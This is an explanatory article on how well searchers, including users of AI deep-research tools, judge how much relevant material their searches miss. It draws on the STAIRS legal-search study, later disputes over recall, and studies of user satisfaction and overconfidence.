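# Users' judgments of what AI research tools fail to find

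## What does it mean to misjudge what a search has missed?

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of how to find relevant documents in a large collection, have measured searches since the late 1950s, mostly by precision and recall. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the search returned. Users can work out precision by reading the results, but they have to guess at recall because it also depends on relevant documents the search didn't return. That guess affects when they stop looking and how far they trust their conclusions.

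More and more of this searching now goes through AI research tools, which use a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) to look for sources and then write a list, summary or report from them. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) gives OpenAI Deep Research, Google Deep Research, Perplexity and Elicit as commercial examples. An ordinary search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list, with the most likely matches first, and the person decides what to open, how far down to read and whether to try other words. An AI research tool takes over most of those decisions. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the standard design. The model sends a query, gets back a handful of titles, addresses and snippets, fetches the full text of some pages and adds them to a pool of evidence. It repeats these steps, then writes a report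 from the pool. A relevant document can be missing from the report because no query returned it, because the program never opened it, or because the program left it out when writing. The program usually determines when to stop searching too, and *Analytical Search* (2026) describes the stopping criteria of such systems as implicit, heuristic or left to the user. Products differ in how much of this process they show the user. According to *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026), Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research exposes its queries, pages and intermediate summaries, while Google's Gemini Deep Research shows only the addresses it visited and summaries of what it retrieved.

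### Relevance, precision and recall

Both figures depend on judgments of relevance, which can be hard to make. Manning, Raghavan and Schütze's textbook chapter *Evaluation in information retrieval* (2009) defines relevance in relation to an information need, not a query. Their example is someone who wants to know whether red wine lowers the risk of heart attack more than white wine does. A document could contain every word of the query (wine, red, white, heart, attack, effective) but be about something else, while another could answer the question but refer only to claret and coronary disease.

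Evaluations of search systems differ in how useful a document must be to count as relevant. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, Blair and Maron (1985) counted a document as relevant if the person who started the search judged it useful. The lecture notes *Test Collections* give the broad rule from TREC, a long-running American series of search evaluations, under which a document is relevant if it contains anything, even one sentence, that an assessor would use in writing a report on the topic.

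People applying the same rule still disagree about what is relevant. *Assessing relevance*, a section of the same textbook, reports that agreement between judges is normally only "fair", with a kappa of 0.67 to 0.8. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.) Swapping one judge for another can change a system's scores considerably, though it rarely changes which system scores higher. Disagreement therefore matters more here, where the absolute figure is important, than it does to engineers comparing systems. If someone believes recall is 60% and a study measures 55%, the difference may come from different judgments of relevance, but a gap of fifty points is much harder to explain that way.

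Suppose a collection has 40,000 documents, of which 200 are relevant to a question. A search returns 50 documents, and 40 of them are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not returned | 160 | 39,790 | 39,950 |
| Total | 200 | 39,800 | 40,000 |

Precision is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Recall is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

The searcher can confirm the 80% in an afternoon by reading the fifty documents. To confirm the 20%, they must know that the collection contains 200 relevant documents, and the only sure way to find that out is to read the other 39,950. A small random sample won't help much, because only about one in 250 of those is relevant. A person who opened a hundred would find nothing relevant about two times in three, and might well feel reassured. The fifty results don't help either, since the same results would mean a recall of 80%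 if the collection contained only 50 relevant documents and 2% if it contained 2,000.

Hoenkamp and van Vugt (2001), in *The Influence of Recall Feedback in Information Retrieval on User Satisfaction*, point out that a user who inspected the whole collection would no longer need the search system. Experimenters have sometimes inspected every document in a small collection. For the Cranfield collection, which British researchers began to assemble in the late 1950s, assessors judged each of 1,398 abstracts against each of 225 queries, more than 300,000 pairs. For much larger collections, researchers have to estimate what a search has missed.

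The same gap opens up when someone evaluates an AI-written report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* scores reports on factual grounding and on consistency across sources, and both scores compare the report with the pool of pages that the agent collected. A relevant document that never entered the pool cannot lower either of them. (A third score, for completeness, compares the report with the question.)

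Recall also depends on which collection the relevant documents are counted in. *Three approaches to measuring recall on the Web* (2020) found five definitions of recall in use and some confusion about what the "collection" is supposed to be. A search could return every relevant record in MEDLINE, the main American database of medical literature, and still miss trials that MEDLINE does not list. A searcher who says "I found nearly everything" may therefore be correct only about the database.

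### Calibration

If the searcher in the example believes that recall is 75% when it is actually 20%, the error is 55 percentage points. These figures are close to the ones Blair and Maron reported for lawyers searching the files of a lawsuit. If the searcher commits only to "at least 75%", the error is at least 55 points.

Calibration is the match between how complete a person believes a search to be and how complete it is. For a single search, the natural measure is the signed error:

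error = believed recall − actual recall

The error is positive when a person is overconfident and negative when they are underconfident. Its average over many searches shows which way the person tends to err. But errors in opposite directions cancel, so the average can be small even when the individual errors are large. It also doesn't show whether the person's belief rises and falls with recall. Here are three imaginary searchers who each run the same three searches.

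| | Belief when recall is 20% | Belief when recall is 40% | Belief when recall is 60% | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 70% | 90% | +30 points |
| Ben | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Cleo | 70% | 70% | 70% | +30 points |

Ben's estimates are the most accurate on average, but Ben can't tell which search went badly. Ana is overconfident about every search but always knows which was weakest, and anyone who knew of this habit could correct for it by subtracting thirty points from Ana's estimates. Cleo is as overconfident as Ana on average, but the same correction would fix only the average, and Cleo, like Ben, still wouldn't know which search went badly. For someone with three searches to improve and limited time, Ana's kind of error is probably the best to have. A study that reports only average error would show the same result for Ana and Cleo.

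### Recall, important omissions and satisfaction

It is easy to confuse a belief about recall with a belief that nothing important is missing. Blair and Maron's lawyers sorted the relevant documents into "vital", "satisfactory" and "marginally relevant", and the recall figure counted all three equally. If 10 of the 200 relevant documents in the earlier example are vital and the other 190 mention the matter in passing, the 40 that the search found might include all 10 vital ones or none. Recall is 20% either way, but in the first case the searcher has lost very little, and in the second the searcher has lost the documents that could decide the matter. Even a search with 95% recall misses 10 of the 200 documents, and those could be the 10 vital ones.

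A person can be right that a search found about 90% of the material and wrong to conclude that it probably found everything that matters. Blair and Maron note that recall can be read as the probability that a relevant document will be retrieved. If each of ten vital documents has a 90% chance of being retrieved, and the chances are independent, the probability of retrieving all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The 35% is only illustrative, because real documents are not independent (a query that misses one memo will tend to miss others in the same jargon) and central documents may be easier to find than obscure ones.

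In a 2009 essay called "Against Recall", Justin Zobel, Alistair Moffat and Laurence Park argued that a searcher who truly needs everything is not reassured by having 90% recall instead of 80%, because the unfound documents are the ones to worry about. The search specialist Daniel Tunkelang, replying on the blog The Noisy Channel, agreed that something in these tasks is all-or-nothing, but said it was whether the person answers the underlying question, usually after several searches. Tunkelang's view seems more convincing. Many questions have the same answer with or without the last tenth of the relevant documents, but others don't, and a searcher can't tell from recall alone which kind of question they have.

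Being satisfied with a search is different from believing it was complete. Hoenkamp and van Vugt gave 32 volunteers 24 tasks each on a simulated search engine and controlled whether the results met the need in the task. Satisfaction with the documents averaged 9.2 on an 11-point scale when they did and 4.2 when they did not. Some result pages also carried a pie chart of the search's supposed recall, with invented values, but overall it made almost no difference to satisfaction. Because the values were invented, the experiment tested how people respond to a displayed figure and leaves open how they would react to real omissions. Still, it suggests that people rate a search by whether it gave them what they wanted. Someone can be very satisfied with a search while knowing that it found only a tenth of what exists, so a high satisfaction score is poor evidence that the user is overconfident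 or that the search was complete.

### One document, several, or all of them

Whether omissions do any harm depends on how many documents the person needs. Cooper's *Expected search length* (1968) accounts for this by measuring search quality as the number of irrelevant documents a person would have to go through before reaching the number of relevant ones they wanted. Hoenkamp and van Vugt illustrate the types of need with a book. One page is enough to learn whether the latest Harry Potter is out, a few pages may be enough to find a bookseller nearby, and a buyer looking for the lowest price on the web needs as many sellers as possible. If 200 pages announce the publication date, a search that returns one of them has a recall of 0.5% but gives the person all the information they need.

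Cooper argued in 1973 that recall was the wrong thing to measure, since documents a user never sees have little bearing on that user's satisfaction. Soergel, in *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, answered that a search should be judged by how well the user then performs the task. By that test, recall is unimportant or even harmful in many searches, and vital in others. A case in Tonta's *Failure Analysis in Document Retrieval Systems* shows why Soergel's test is better. A health professional searched MEDLINE for a medical procedure, found only records showing it was safe, and missed the records of deaths associated with it. The searcher could still have been satisfied with the results.

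Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023), in *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, give the more general reason for wanting to find every relevant document. They tie recall to the position of the last relevant document in a ranking, and show that a system that does well by this standard also does well for the user it serves worst. Finding every relevant document is therefore the safe course when nobody knows in advance which one will matter.

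Systematic reviews, which gather the research on a question to reach an overall answer, are the clearest case. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces these reviews in health care, requires authors to search registers of clinical trials as well as databases of published papers. Its conduct standards call for searches "as extensive as possible", partly to reduce publication bias, the distortion that arises when some results are more likely to be published than others. Cochrane's training slides *Searching for studies* (2022) add that a limited search may find an unrepresentative set of studies. Missing a tenth of the trials at random would make a review's estimate somewhat less precise, but missing the tenth with disappointing results could lead the review to recommend a treatment that doesn't work. The National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care* (2011) also warns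 that unrepresentative evidence could lead to wrong clinical recommendations.

Legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side obtains documents from the other, also calls for high recall, though the law does not require every relevant document. The American federal rule, as reproduced in EDRM's *Rule 26*, covers material that is relevant to a claim or defence and "proportional to the needs of the case". In a 2016 product-liability case over Bard's blood-clot filters, summarised by eDiscovery Law, the court did not make the company search its foreign branches for letters to regulators, because it considered the letters "only marginally relevant" and the burden of finding them substantial. The court explicitly weighed a passing mention differently from a central document, a distinction that a recall score cannot reflect.

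In a patent or novelty search, a single earlier document describing the same invention can defeat the claim. The searcher hopes to find nothing, but an empty result is reassuring only if the search would have found such a document had one existed. Any statement that no evidence exists depends on the same condition. Tunkelang calls this the problem of information availability and encountered it during a pregnancy in the family. After a doctor mentioned a possible complication of the birth, Tunkelang spent hours online looking for an analysis that compared its risks with those of a Caesarean section. Tunkelang found none, and could not tell whether one existed or when to stop looking. Even precision does not help here, because there are no relevant results to read. Recall is zero if a relevant document exists and undefined (zero divided by zero) if none does, but the searcher cannot tell the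 two cases apart because neither produces a relevant result.

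## What did the STAIRS study show about lawyers' confidence in their searches?

STAIRS was an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words. In an experiment published in 1985, Blair and Maron measured how much of the relevant evidence a company's lawyers could find with it. A confidentiality agreement kept them from naming the lawsuit. *Text retrieval* (Bauman, 1994), an article based partly on an interview with Blair, revealed that the company was the engineering firm Bechtel and that the case concerned BART, the San Francisco area's rail system. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) added that the city was suing the contractors who built BART over cost overruns, missed deadlines and poor performance, with $237 million at stake.

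The poor result is unlikely to be wishful thinking, because Blair worked for Bechtel at the time and had reasons to hope for a good one. Bechtel had other lawsuits pending and wanted its opponents to think it could find its evidence. IBM was trying to sell STAIRS for large cases like this one and claimed that its own tests showed recall of 80 to 90%.

### The searches

The collection represented just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages on paper. *Full Text Retrieval* (Blair, 1986) explains that "full text" is a slight exaggeration, because editors generally entered only the most significant parts of each document. The searchers were the two lawyers who led the defence and two paralegals. They knew the material unusually well, having spent a year choosing the documents, and IBM brought potential customers to watch them use the system.

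The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. A paralegal turned each request into queries, ran them, and sent the lawyer copies of the documents that seemed to answer it. The lawyer graded the documents, then either asked for more searching and gave written reasons, or stated in writing that the results were satisfactory. Many queries went through ten or more revisions. Blair and Maron began measuring recall only after the lawyer had approved the results.

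They calculated precision and recall for 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%. Recall averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points. Half of the searches found less than 15% of the relevant documents, and only one found more than 50%, with a recall of 78.7%. The worst search found 2.8%, but every document it returned was relevant, so the results would not have looked wrong to the lawyer reading them.

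The searches did better on the documents that mattered most, though still far worse than the lawyers required. Blair recalculated recall under stricter definitions of relevance:

| Documents counted as relevant | Average recall | Lawyers' stated minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Vital, satisfactory and marginal | 20.0% | 75% |
| Vital and satisfactory | 25.3% | none given |
| Vital only | 48.2% | 100% |

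The last figure leaves out 13 requests for which neither the lawyers nor the evaluators found any vital document. If each of those requests had at least one that everybody missed, recall for vital documents would fall to 32.6%.

Much of the trouble came from people using different words for the same event. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident in which, according to Bauman, an automated train ran through the last station on the line and into the parking lot. People who were angry about it called it an "accident", while people who might be blamed called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with "We all know why we're here".

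The size of the collection made this worse. A single common word could return more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals often required four or five terms to appear together. A query finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of each word and the document contains it, so a five-word query has ten conditions to meet. Blair and Maron calculated that if each condition has an independent 70% chance of being met, the query finds 0.7^10 of the relevant documents, or less than 3%. The lawyers' searches did better partly because each one pooled the results of several queries.

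Blair and Maron also had the lawyers repeat five of the searches at the terminal themselves, to check whether the use of paralegals explained the low recall. Average recall rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### How the evaluators looked for missed documents

Blair and Maron could not use a random sample of the whole collection to estimate what the lawyers had missed. Most requests had between 100 and 200 relevant documents, at most half a percent of the collection, and when the evaluators tried a random sample as a control, it contained no missed documents.

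They therefore sampled only where missed documents were likely to be, using a procedure Blair describes. If a lawyer was satisfied with the results of a search for documents containing "accident", "Fremont" (the station) and "train", the evaluators would look at documents containing exactly two of the words, and then at documents containing only one. These sets don't overlap, and none of them includes anything the lawyer's query had returned. With n terms, there are 2^n ways of requiring or excluding each one. Requiring every term gives the lawyer's own results, and excluding every term gives most of the collection, so neither is useful here. That leaves 2^n − 2 sets, which is six for a three-term query and fourteen for a four-term one.

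The evaluators then widened the sets with synonyms, so that "accident" might become "accident or incident or difficulty". In one search for synonyms, documents about "trap correction" led them to others that called the same thing "wire warp", and then to the "shunt correction system". The system's inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and people who had tested it in another city called it the "air truck". The evaluators spent more than forty hours on this one search and stopped only because they ran out of time.

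Blair and Maron drew random samples from the sets and gave them to the lawyers to grade, without telling them that the documents had not come from their own searches. The lawyers graded very consistently. When Blair and Maron sent them the same documents again, sometimes months later, a few slipped a grade, but none changed from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse.

In this example of the calculation, which uses invented numbers, the lawyer's three-word search found 40 relevant documents, and the evaluators sampled the three sets of documents that contain two of the words.

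| Set | Documents in set | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accident, Fremont, not train | 200 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| accident, train, not Fremont | 400 | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| Fremont, train, not accident | 300 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The search appears to have missed 140 relevant documents, so its recall is 40 out of 180, or 22%. But if another 60 relevant documents that the evaluators didn't look for use only one of the words, or none of them, recall is 40 out of 240, or 17%. Documents outside the sampled sets can only add to the number missed, which is why Blair and Maron called their figures maximum values. The maximum is approximate for any one search, because a sample could by chance contain a higher share of relevant documents than the set it came from, making the recall estimate too low. For the average over all 40 searches, Blair gives a 95% margin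 of 4.9 percentage points either way, far too small to raise 20% to 75%.

The true average was probably lower than 20%. Blair and Maron thought they might not have found even half of the missed documents. If a search credited with 20% recall had missed twice as many documents as estimated, its recall would be 11%. Evaluators can easily overestimate recall, just as searchers can, and Blair remarks that a sloppy evaluator "can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations". Someone who looks half-heartedly for missed documents will find few and report high recall.

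### Did the lawyers believe they had found 75%?

Later writers usually describe the lawyers' belief as a number. Wickens and Seidler, in *Information Access and Usability*, report that the searchers "believed they were recovering 75 to 80 percent" of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron's 1985 paper does not mention 80%, and it first gives 75% as a requirement, which the lawyers "stipulated" as the minimum they had to be able to retrieve. The paper later explains that a lawyer's written statement of satisfaction meant that "in his or her judgment" the search had found more than 75%. The results section then presents the figure as what the lawyers "believed".

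According to Blair's retrospective, the researchers told the lawyers to search until they had enough to conduct the defence. The lawyers themselves volunteered the requirements to find 75% of the relevant documents and every vital one. Blair writes that they "always finished their searches with the belief" that they had reached 75%.

Neither the original paper nor Blair's two later articles mentions anyone asking a lawyer, at the end of a search, what share of the documents it had found. That the lawyers believed they had found 75% is an inference from the fact that they needed that share and said they were satisfied. But people also say they are satisfied because they are tired or because the results seem good enough. These lawyers were grading hundreds of documents a day on top of their other cases. The BART suit had also just been settled before the experiment, so nobody's defence depended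 on the searches. The same inference would also imply that the lawyers believed they had found every vital document, which Blair and Maron never suggest.

The lawyers do, however, seem to have thought about what was missing. They sometimes said they remembered more relevant documents than a search had found, and kept searching. Blair and Maron write that the lawyers were "astonished" when they learned the results, which they probably would not have been if they had stopped out of fatigue while suspecting that most of the evidence was still in the database.

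The lawyers' astonishment is probably the best evidence of overconfidence in the experiment, but it isn't a numerical estimate. The closest we have is Bauman's statement that the attorneys thought they were getting "most of the relevant documents". Even if they believed only that each search had found more than half, they were wrong about 39 of the 40 searches, and by an average of at least 30 percentage points. If they held each search to a 75% standard, the average error was at least 55 points.

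The experiment can't show whether the lawyers had any sense of which searches had gone badly. They signed off on both the search that found 2.8% and the one that found 78.7%, which implies only that they believed each had met the same minimum. They may have felt surer of the second. The study also included only two lawyers working on a single case, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of how common their error is.

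Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers were confident because they saw mostly relevant documents and mistook high precision for high recall. If so, the lawyers should have stopped whenever precision was high, but they asked for more searching on several requests where precision was already above 75%, and at least once when it was 100%. On other requests, precision fell sharply as the search went on, and they still ended up satisfied. Precision was higher than average (85% against 79%) for the requests where they accepted the first results, but the difference was not statistically significant. Blair concluded that the cause was more complex than confusing precision with recall. Ten years later, he attributed the lawyers' confidence to how easily they had found some relevant documents, a mistake that the information scientist Don Swanson had called the "fallacy of abundance".

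### Was 20% recall unusual?

The argument that followed was mostly about full-text searching. In *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems*, Salton (1986) argued that the performance Blair and Maron had measured was typical of working systems and even "a high order of retrieval effectiveness". Salton mainly compared it with that of Medlars, a medical search service whose staff indexed documents by hand. In a 1960s evaluation with about 300 queries and more than 700,000 documents, Medlars averaged 58% recall and 50% precision. Narrow Medlars searches had 19% recall and about 80% precision, almost exactly the STAIRS result, while broad ones had 89% recall and 20% precision. In Salton's view, the STAIRS searches were simply narrow, and the lawyers could have found more relevant documents by accepting more irrelevant ones. Salton also pointed out that Blair and Maron recommended hand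 indexing without having a hand-indexed version of the collection to compare with.

That last criticism is fair, but the claim that 20% recall was good is harder to accept, partly because of Salton's own evidence. He cited a NASA test on 44,000 documents, about as many as in the BART collection, in which automatic searching of titles and abstracts had 78% recall and 63% precision. Salton used this test to show that automatic searching could beat hand indexing, and acknowledged that the NASA searches were "substantially more effective" than the STAIRS ones.

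Blair and Maron had already argued that broader searches of a large collection return more documents than anyone can read. They later replied to Salton point by point in *Full-text information retrieval* (Blair and Maron, 1990). Blair had meanwhile questioned the older recall figures, including those for Medlars, citing Swanson's argument that the methods behind them were biased. Evaluators had relied on experts, or on searchers' predictions, to identify the documents a search should have found. If these methods missed many relevant documents, then Medlars searches never reached 89% recall, and Salton loses the evidence that broadening a search works so well. But lower figures for Medlars would also make 20% look more normal, which would support Salton's other claim.

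The lawyers overestimated their recall by the same amount whether 20% is a poor result or a typical one. If it is typical, other people who expect 75% from such a system will be just as wrong. Salton did not defend the lawyers by arguing that they had knowingly chosen narrow searches. He accepted that they needed high recall and did not discuss what they believed.

People who favoured full-text searching often cited a 1985 study by Carol Tenopir, in which full-text searches found more relevant articles from the *Harvard Business Review* than searches of abstracts or index terms did. According to Blair, the collection had fewer than 1,000 documents, a panel of experts judged relevance, and nobody revised a query after seeing the results. More importantly, Tenopir measured *relative* recall, which is one method's share of the relevant documents found by all the methods combined, so documents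 that every method missed don't count. Full-text searches found 3.5 relevant documents on average. If all the methods together had found five, relative recall would be 70%, but if the collection contained fifty relevant documents, true recall would be 7%. Tenopir's result is therefore compatible with Blair and Maron's, and Tenopir did not claim otherwise (readers drew the comparison). The study compared kinds of search, so it has no bearing on how much searchers think they have found.

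Other critics suspected that the BART documents were unusually hard to search because of their slang, euphemisms and engineers' jargon, and that judges' opinions would be easier because their language is more predictable. Blair cites Dabney's *The Curse of Thamus* (1986) as the most prominent study to find the same poor results in case law. But its abstract describes a review of recent research, which concludes that legal search systems could perform better. It is therefore an argument for extending Blair and Maron's result to case law, which is weaker support than a second measurement. Blair also mentions internal studies with the same results at the legal database Westlaw, but his only source is a personal communication. Even if case law is just as hard to search, the lawyers who search it may not be overconfident, because a lawyer could find a fifth of the relevant cases and know that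 most were missing.

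## Do other searchers also overestimate what they have found?

Blair and Maron had to infer what their lawyers believed from what the lawyers had signed. At about the same time, Baruch Fischhoff, Donald MacGregor and Lyn Blackshaw were studying the question more directly, by comparing how well people expected to do in a search with how well they did. They worked in behavioural decision theory, which studies how people make decisions and what tends to go wrong. They treated a search as a series of decisions about where to look next, and expected people to misjudge their chances of success much as they do in other decisions.

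### Judging the chance of success

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1986), in *Calibrating databases*, asked people to find information in the *Statistical Abstract of the United States*, a government volume of statistical tables. Participants had unrealistic expectations of how quickly they would find it. Fischhoff and MacGregor thought it might help people to list several places where the information could be before choosing one. In 1987, they and a third researcher concluded that users of electronic databases overstated how successful their searches were.

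Blackshaw and Fischhoff (1988), in *Decision making in online searching*, found that people were only moderately sensitive to their chances of success and were overconfident on all but the easiest tasks. These invented figures illustrate such a pattern.

| Task | People who succeed | Average stated chance of success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 85% | −5 points |
| Medium | 60% | 75% | +15 points |
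| Hard | 30% | 65% | +35 points |

From the easy task to the hard one, the success rate falls by 60 points but confidence falls by only 20. These searchers are between Ana, the imaginary searcher whose estimates rose and fell exactly with recall, and Cleo, who always guessed 70%. They can tell which task is hardest, but they badly underestimate how much harder it is.

Even people who aren't vain will tend to be overconfident about hard tasks, and may be underconfident about easy ones, if their estimates vary less than the true values. The average overconfidence that a study reports therefore depends partly on which tasks the researchers chose. With the figures above, a study would find people slightly underconfident if it used only the easy task and overconfident by 35 points if it used only the hard one.

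Recall also differs from the chance of finding a particular answer. Someone who looks up the population of Ohio can usually tell whether they found it, but someone who has collected forty papers on a treatment gets no clear sign that the search has succeeded. This probably makes recall harder to judge, which would put it among the tasks where people are overconfident, but that is an extrapolation from a different kind of judgment. If the pattern applies to recall, people should overestimate their recall most when they have found least. The STAIRS searches are consistent with this, but nearly all of them had low recall, so they can't show how people judge a search that went well.

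People's expectations can look very accurate on simple tasks. In *Ordinary Search Engine Users assessing Difficulty, Effort, and Outcome* (2012), 56 people each received six simple search tasks. They predicted how difficult each task would be, how much time and how many queries it would take, and whether they would find the right result. About 90% of the predictions were correct (266 of 295 for difficulty).

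This fits Blackshaw and Fischhoff's exception for the easiest tasks, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers counted a prediction as correct if the person gave the same answer in a questionnaire after the task. Someone who expected to find the right page, found a wrong one and believed it would have given the same answer both times. The 90% figure therefore shows that simple searches rarely surprised people, which would also happen if they never discovered their mistakes.

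In *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, White and Horvitz recruited people online to search for whether various medical treatments work. They asked the searchers what they believed and how confident they were before, during and after the search, and treated the conclusions of Cochrane reviews as correct. The searchers were significantly overconfident, and this affected how far they changed their minds as they read. The searchers also favoured information that agreed with what they already believed, even after White and Horvitz controlled for the number and ranking of the results that supported each answer.

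A person can be confidently wrong about a treatment because the search missed the best evidence or because they misread the evidence it found. The experiment does not separate these causes, so we can't tell from it how much of the overconfidence was about missing documents. It does show that finding and reading more pages does not always correct a searcher who started out too sure.

Few researchers have asked people to estimate recall. In *Users' stopping behaviors and estimates of recall*, Dostert and Kelly (2009) studied these estimates together with people's decisions to stop searching. Maxwell (2020) cites their work as echoing an earlier finding that people stop when what they have found feels "good enough". If so, when someone stops is poor evidence of how much they believe they have found.

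It can be reasonable to stop searching with much still unfound. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes stopping as a decision that weighs the benefits of continuing against the drawbacks, and cites evidence that a conclusion can be clear before anyone has examined all the relevant documents. To learn whether people who stop are overconfident, a researcher has to ask them what they think they have missed.

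### Satisfaction with poor results

Much of the remaining evidence consists of satisfaction ratings. As libraries replaced card catalogues and printed indexes with computers, researchers repeatedly found people pleased with poor results. Applegate called these cases "false positives" in a 1993 paper. Steffey and Meyer had reported in 1989 that library patrons liked the new electronic indexes so much that the number and value of the references they found didn't matter.

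In 1994, Lancaster and colleagues compared professional librarians with university faculty and graduate students searching a database on CD-ROM. The faculty and students found only about a third of the really important items. The researchers wrote that many users "express satisfaction even when they achieve very poor results", and suspected that people were too impressed by the new technology. The STAIRS searches found a larger share of vital documents, 48%, although the two studies used different collections and definitions of importance.

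In an experiment published in 2001, Charles Hildreth tried to explain false positives. Sixty-four undergraduates at the University of Oklahoma searched the University of Tulsa's library catalogue for books. Half used an old text version and half used a new web version. In each half, 16 students had easy tasks and 16 had hard ones. Hildreth awarded points for the relevance of the books they wrote down and converted the totals to a score out of 100. On the satisfaction scale, "satisfied" counted for 15 points and "very satisfied" for 20.

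| Catalogue and tasks | Average search score (out of 100) | Average satisfaction (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 81.6 | 13.75 |
| Web, easy | 84.0 | 15.31 |
| Text, hard | 70.6 | 13.75 |
| Web, hard | 75.6 | 13.75 |

The students with hard tasks did significantly worse than those with easy ones but were about as satisfied. Across all 64 students, Hildreth found no significant association between search score and satisfaction. Satisfaction rose with how easy students found the catalogue to use (a correlation of 0.60) and how useful they thought it was (0.71). Hildreth concluded that an easier catalogue might produce more false positives.

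The experiment is weaker evidence that searchers overestimate what they have found than it may seem. Three of the four groups averaged slightly below "satisfied", and about six of the 16 students in the lowest-scoring group chose the middle of the scale or lower. With 64 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link between performance and satisfaction. Average performance also differed by only 13 points across the groups, so the students had little reason to differ much in satisfaction.

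A more serious limitation is that the score did not reflect how many relevant books students missed. The tasks asked for one or two suitable books at a time, so if the library had thirty on a subject and a student wrote down two good ones, missing the other twenty-eight did not lower the score. Hildreth's result is about whether people notice they have done a task badly, which is related to noticing omissions but isn't the same.

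### Does satisfaction depend on recall?

*A Study of Information Seeking and Retrieving. II. Users, Questions, and Effectiveness* (Saracevic and Kantor, 1988) appears to answer this question directly. Forty people, most of them academics or graduate students, each supplied a question from their own work. Five paid searchers and the project's staff ran nine searches for each question on DIALOG, a commercial database service. The researchers combined the results, removed duplicates and sent up to about 150 documents to the person who had supplied the question to grade. Each person also rated their satisfaction with the results.

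Satisfaction was associated with precision. The odds that a search for a person's question had above-average precision were 2.49 times as high when that person was more satisfied than average. For recall, the odds ratio was 0.92, which was statistically indistinguishable from 1 (no relationship). People may be responding to the irrelevant documents they see, without accounting for relevant ones the search missed.

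But the design makes the recall figure hard to interpret. People rated the combined results of all nine searches, while Saracevic and Kantor calculated recall separately for each search, as its share of the relevant documents that the nine had found together. Suppose that for one question all nine searches find the same ten relevant documents. Each search has a recall of 100%, and the person receives ten relevant documents. For another question, each search finds ten that the others missed. Each has a recall of 11%, but the person receives ninety relevant documents and may well be happier than the first. Recall calculated this way mostly measures how far the searches overlapped, which the person receiving the results never saw.

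Saracevic and Kantor knew they could not calculate what share of the relevant material in the database all nine searches had missed. They wrote, "Users cannot tell what is missing any more than searchers or systems can." Their figures don't test this claim, though it may be true. The precision result is better supported, because the combined set that people graded included irrelevant documents from the individual searches.

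In the same study, satisfaction was only loosely tied to a search's value. Twenty-four of the 40 people rated their satisfaction in the top two points of a five-point scale, but only 18 rated the results that highly for helping to solve their research problem. The searches also may not have been meant to be exhaustive, since 36 people had asked for a precise search and only two for a broad one. A person who asks for a few good papers can be satisfied with them without overestimating how much of the relevant literature the search found.

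The participants had some sense of what there was to find. They rated how likely it was that public knowledge existed on the subject of their question. When the rating was above average, the odds that a retrieved document was relevant were 1.67 times as high. This is one of the few signs that searchers can judge anything about material they haven't seen. But the ratings explained only about 10% of the variation in precision and had no significant relationship with recall.

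Su (1994), in *The relevance of recall and precision in user evaluation*, seems to have reached the opposite conclusion about satisfaction. Six professional searchers worked with 40 people from a university, who each had their own question. People's judgments of a search's success were significantly correlated with their satisfaction with its completeness, but not with its precision. Su concluded that people seemed to care more about absolute recall than about precision.

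Users may well care about completeness, but their satisfaction with it is another opinion, and Su did not directly test absolute recall. If every search in the study had found 20% of the relevant documents, some users might still have thought theirs was nearly complete while others had doubts. The confident users would probably have called their searches successful, producing the same correlation between satisfaction with completeness and success even though nobody could tell good recall from bad.

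In a 1996 paper, Su did report a correlation between recall and people's satisfaction with their results as a whole, and noted that people gave low ratings when a search failed to retrieve relevant references. But a search that returns nothing relevant is easier to recognize as a failure than one that returns some good references and misses many more.

In interviews, people often say that they know their searches are incomplete. In a 2007 study, Mansourian and Ford interviewed 37 staff and students in university biology departments, who worried about missing important information and thought the consequences could range from trivial to disastrous. How much they thought they had missed, and how important they thought it was, seemed likely to affect when they stopped searching. Zach found in 2005 that senior arts administrators mostly stopped because they were satisfied or had run out of time.

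Such people can be satisfied without being overconfident, but they may not know how much they have missed. A person who says "I'm sure there's more" may be imagining another ten papers when there are two hundred. Satisfaction ratings can't show whether people overestimate what they have found, because a rating of four out of five is not an estimate that recall is 80%, and subtracting actual recall from it would be meaningless.

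### People who go on after they have enough

Some searchers seem to stop too late, whereas people who overestimated what they had found would probably stop too early. In *Search Behaviour Before and After Search Success* (2016), Zhuang, Toms and Demartini analysed the logs of 381 people who used an experimental search system to choose between two options. Each person did three tasks, for a total of 1,143 sessions.

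For each task, the researchers had drawn up between one and five sets of documents, each containing everything needed for one way of reaching an answer. They could then see when a person had looked at every document in a set, which happened in all but 39 of the sessions. In an earlier analysis of the same data, Toms and two other colleagues had found that people reached this point, on average, before the session was 40% over, and then carried on.

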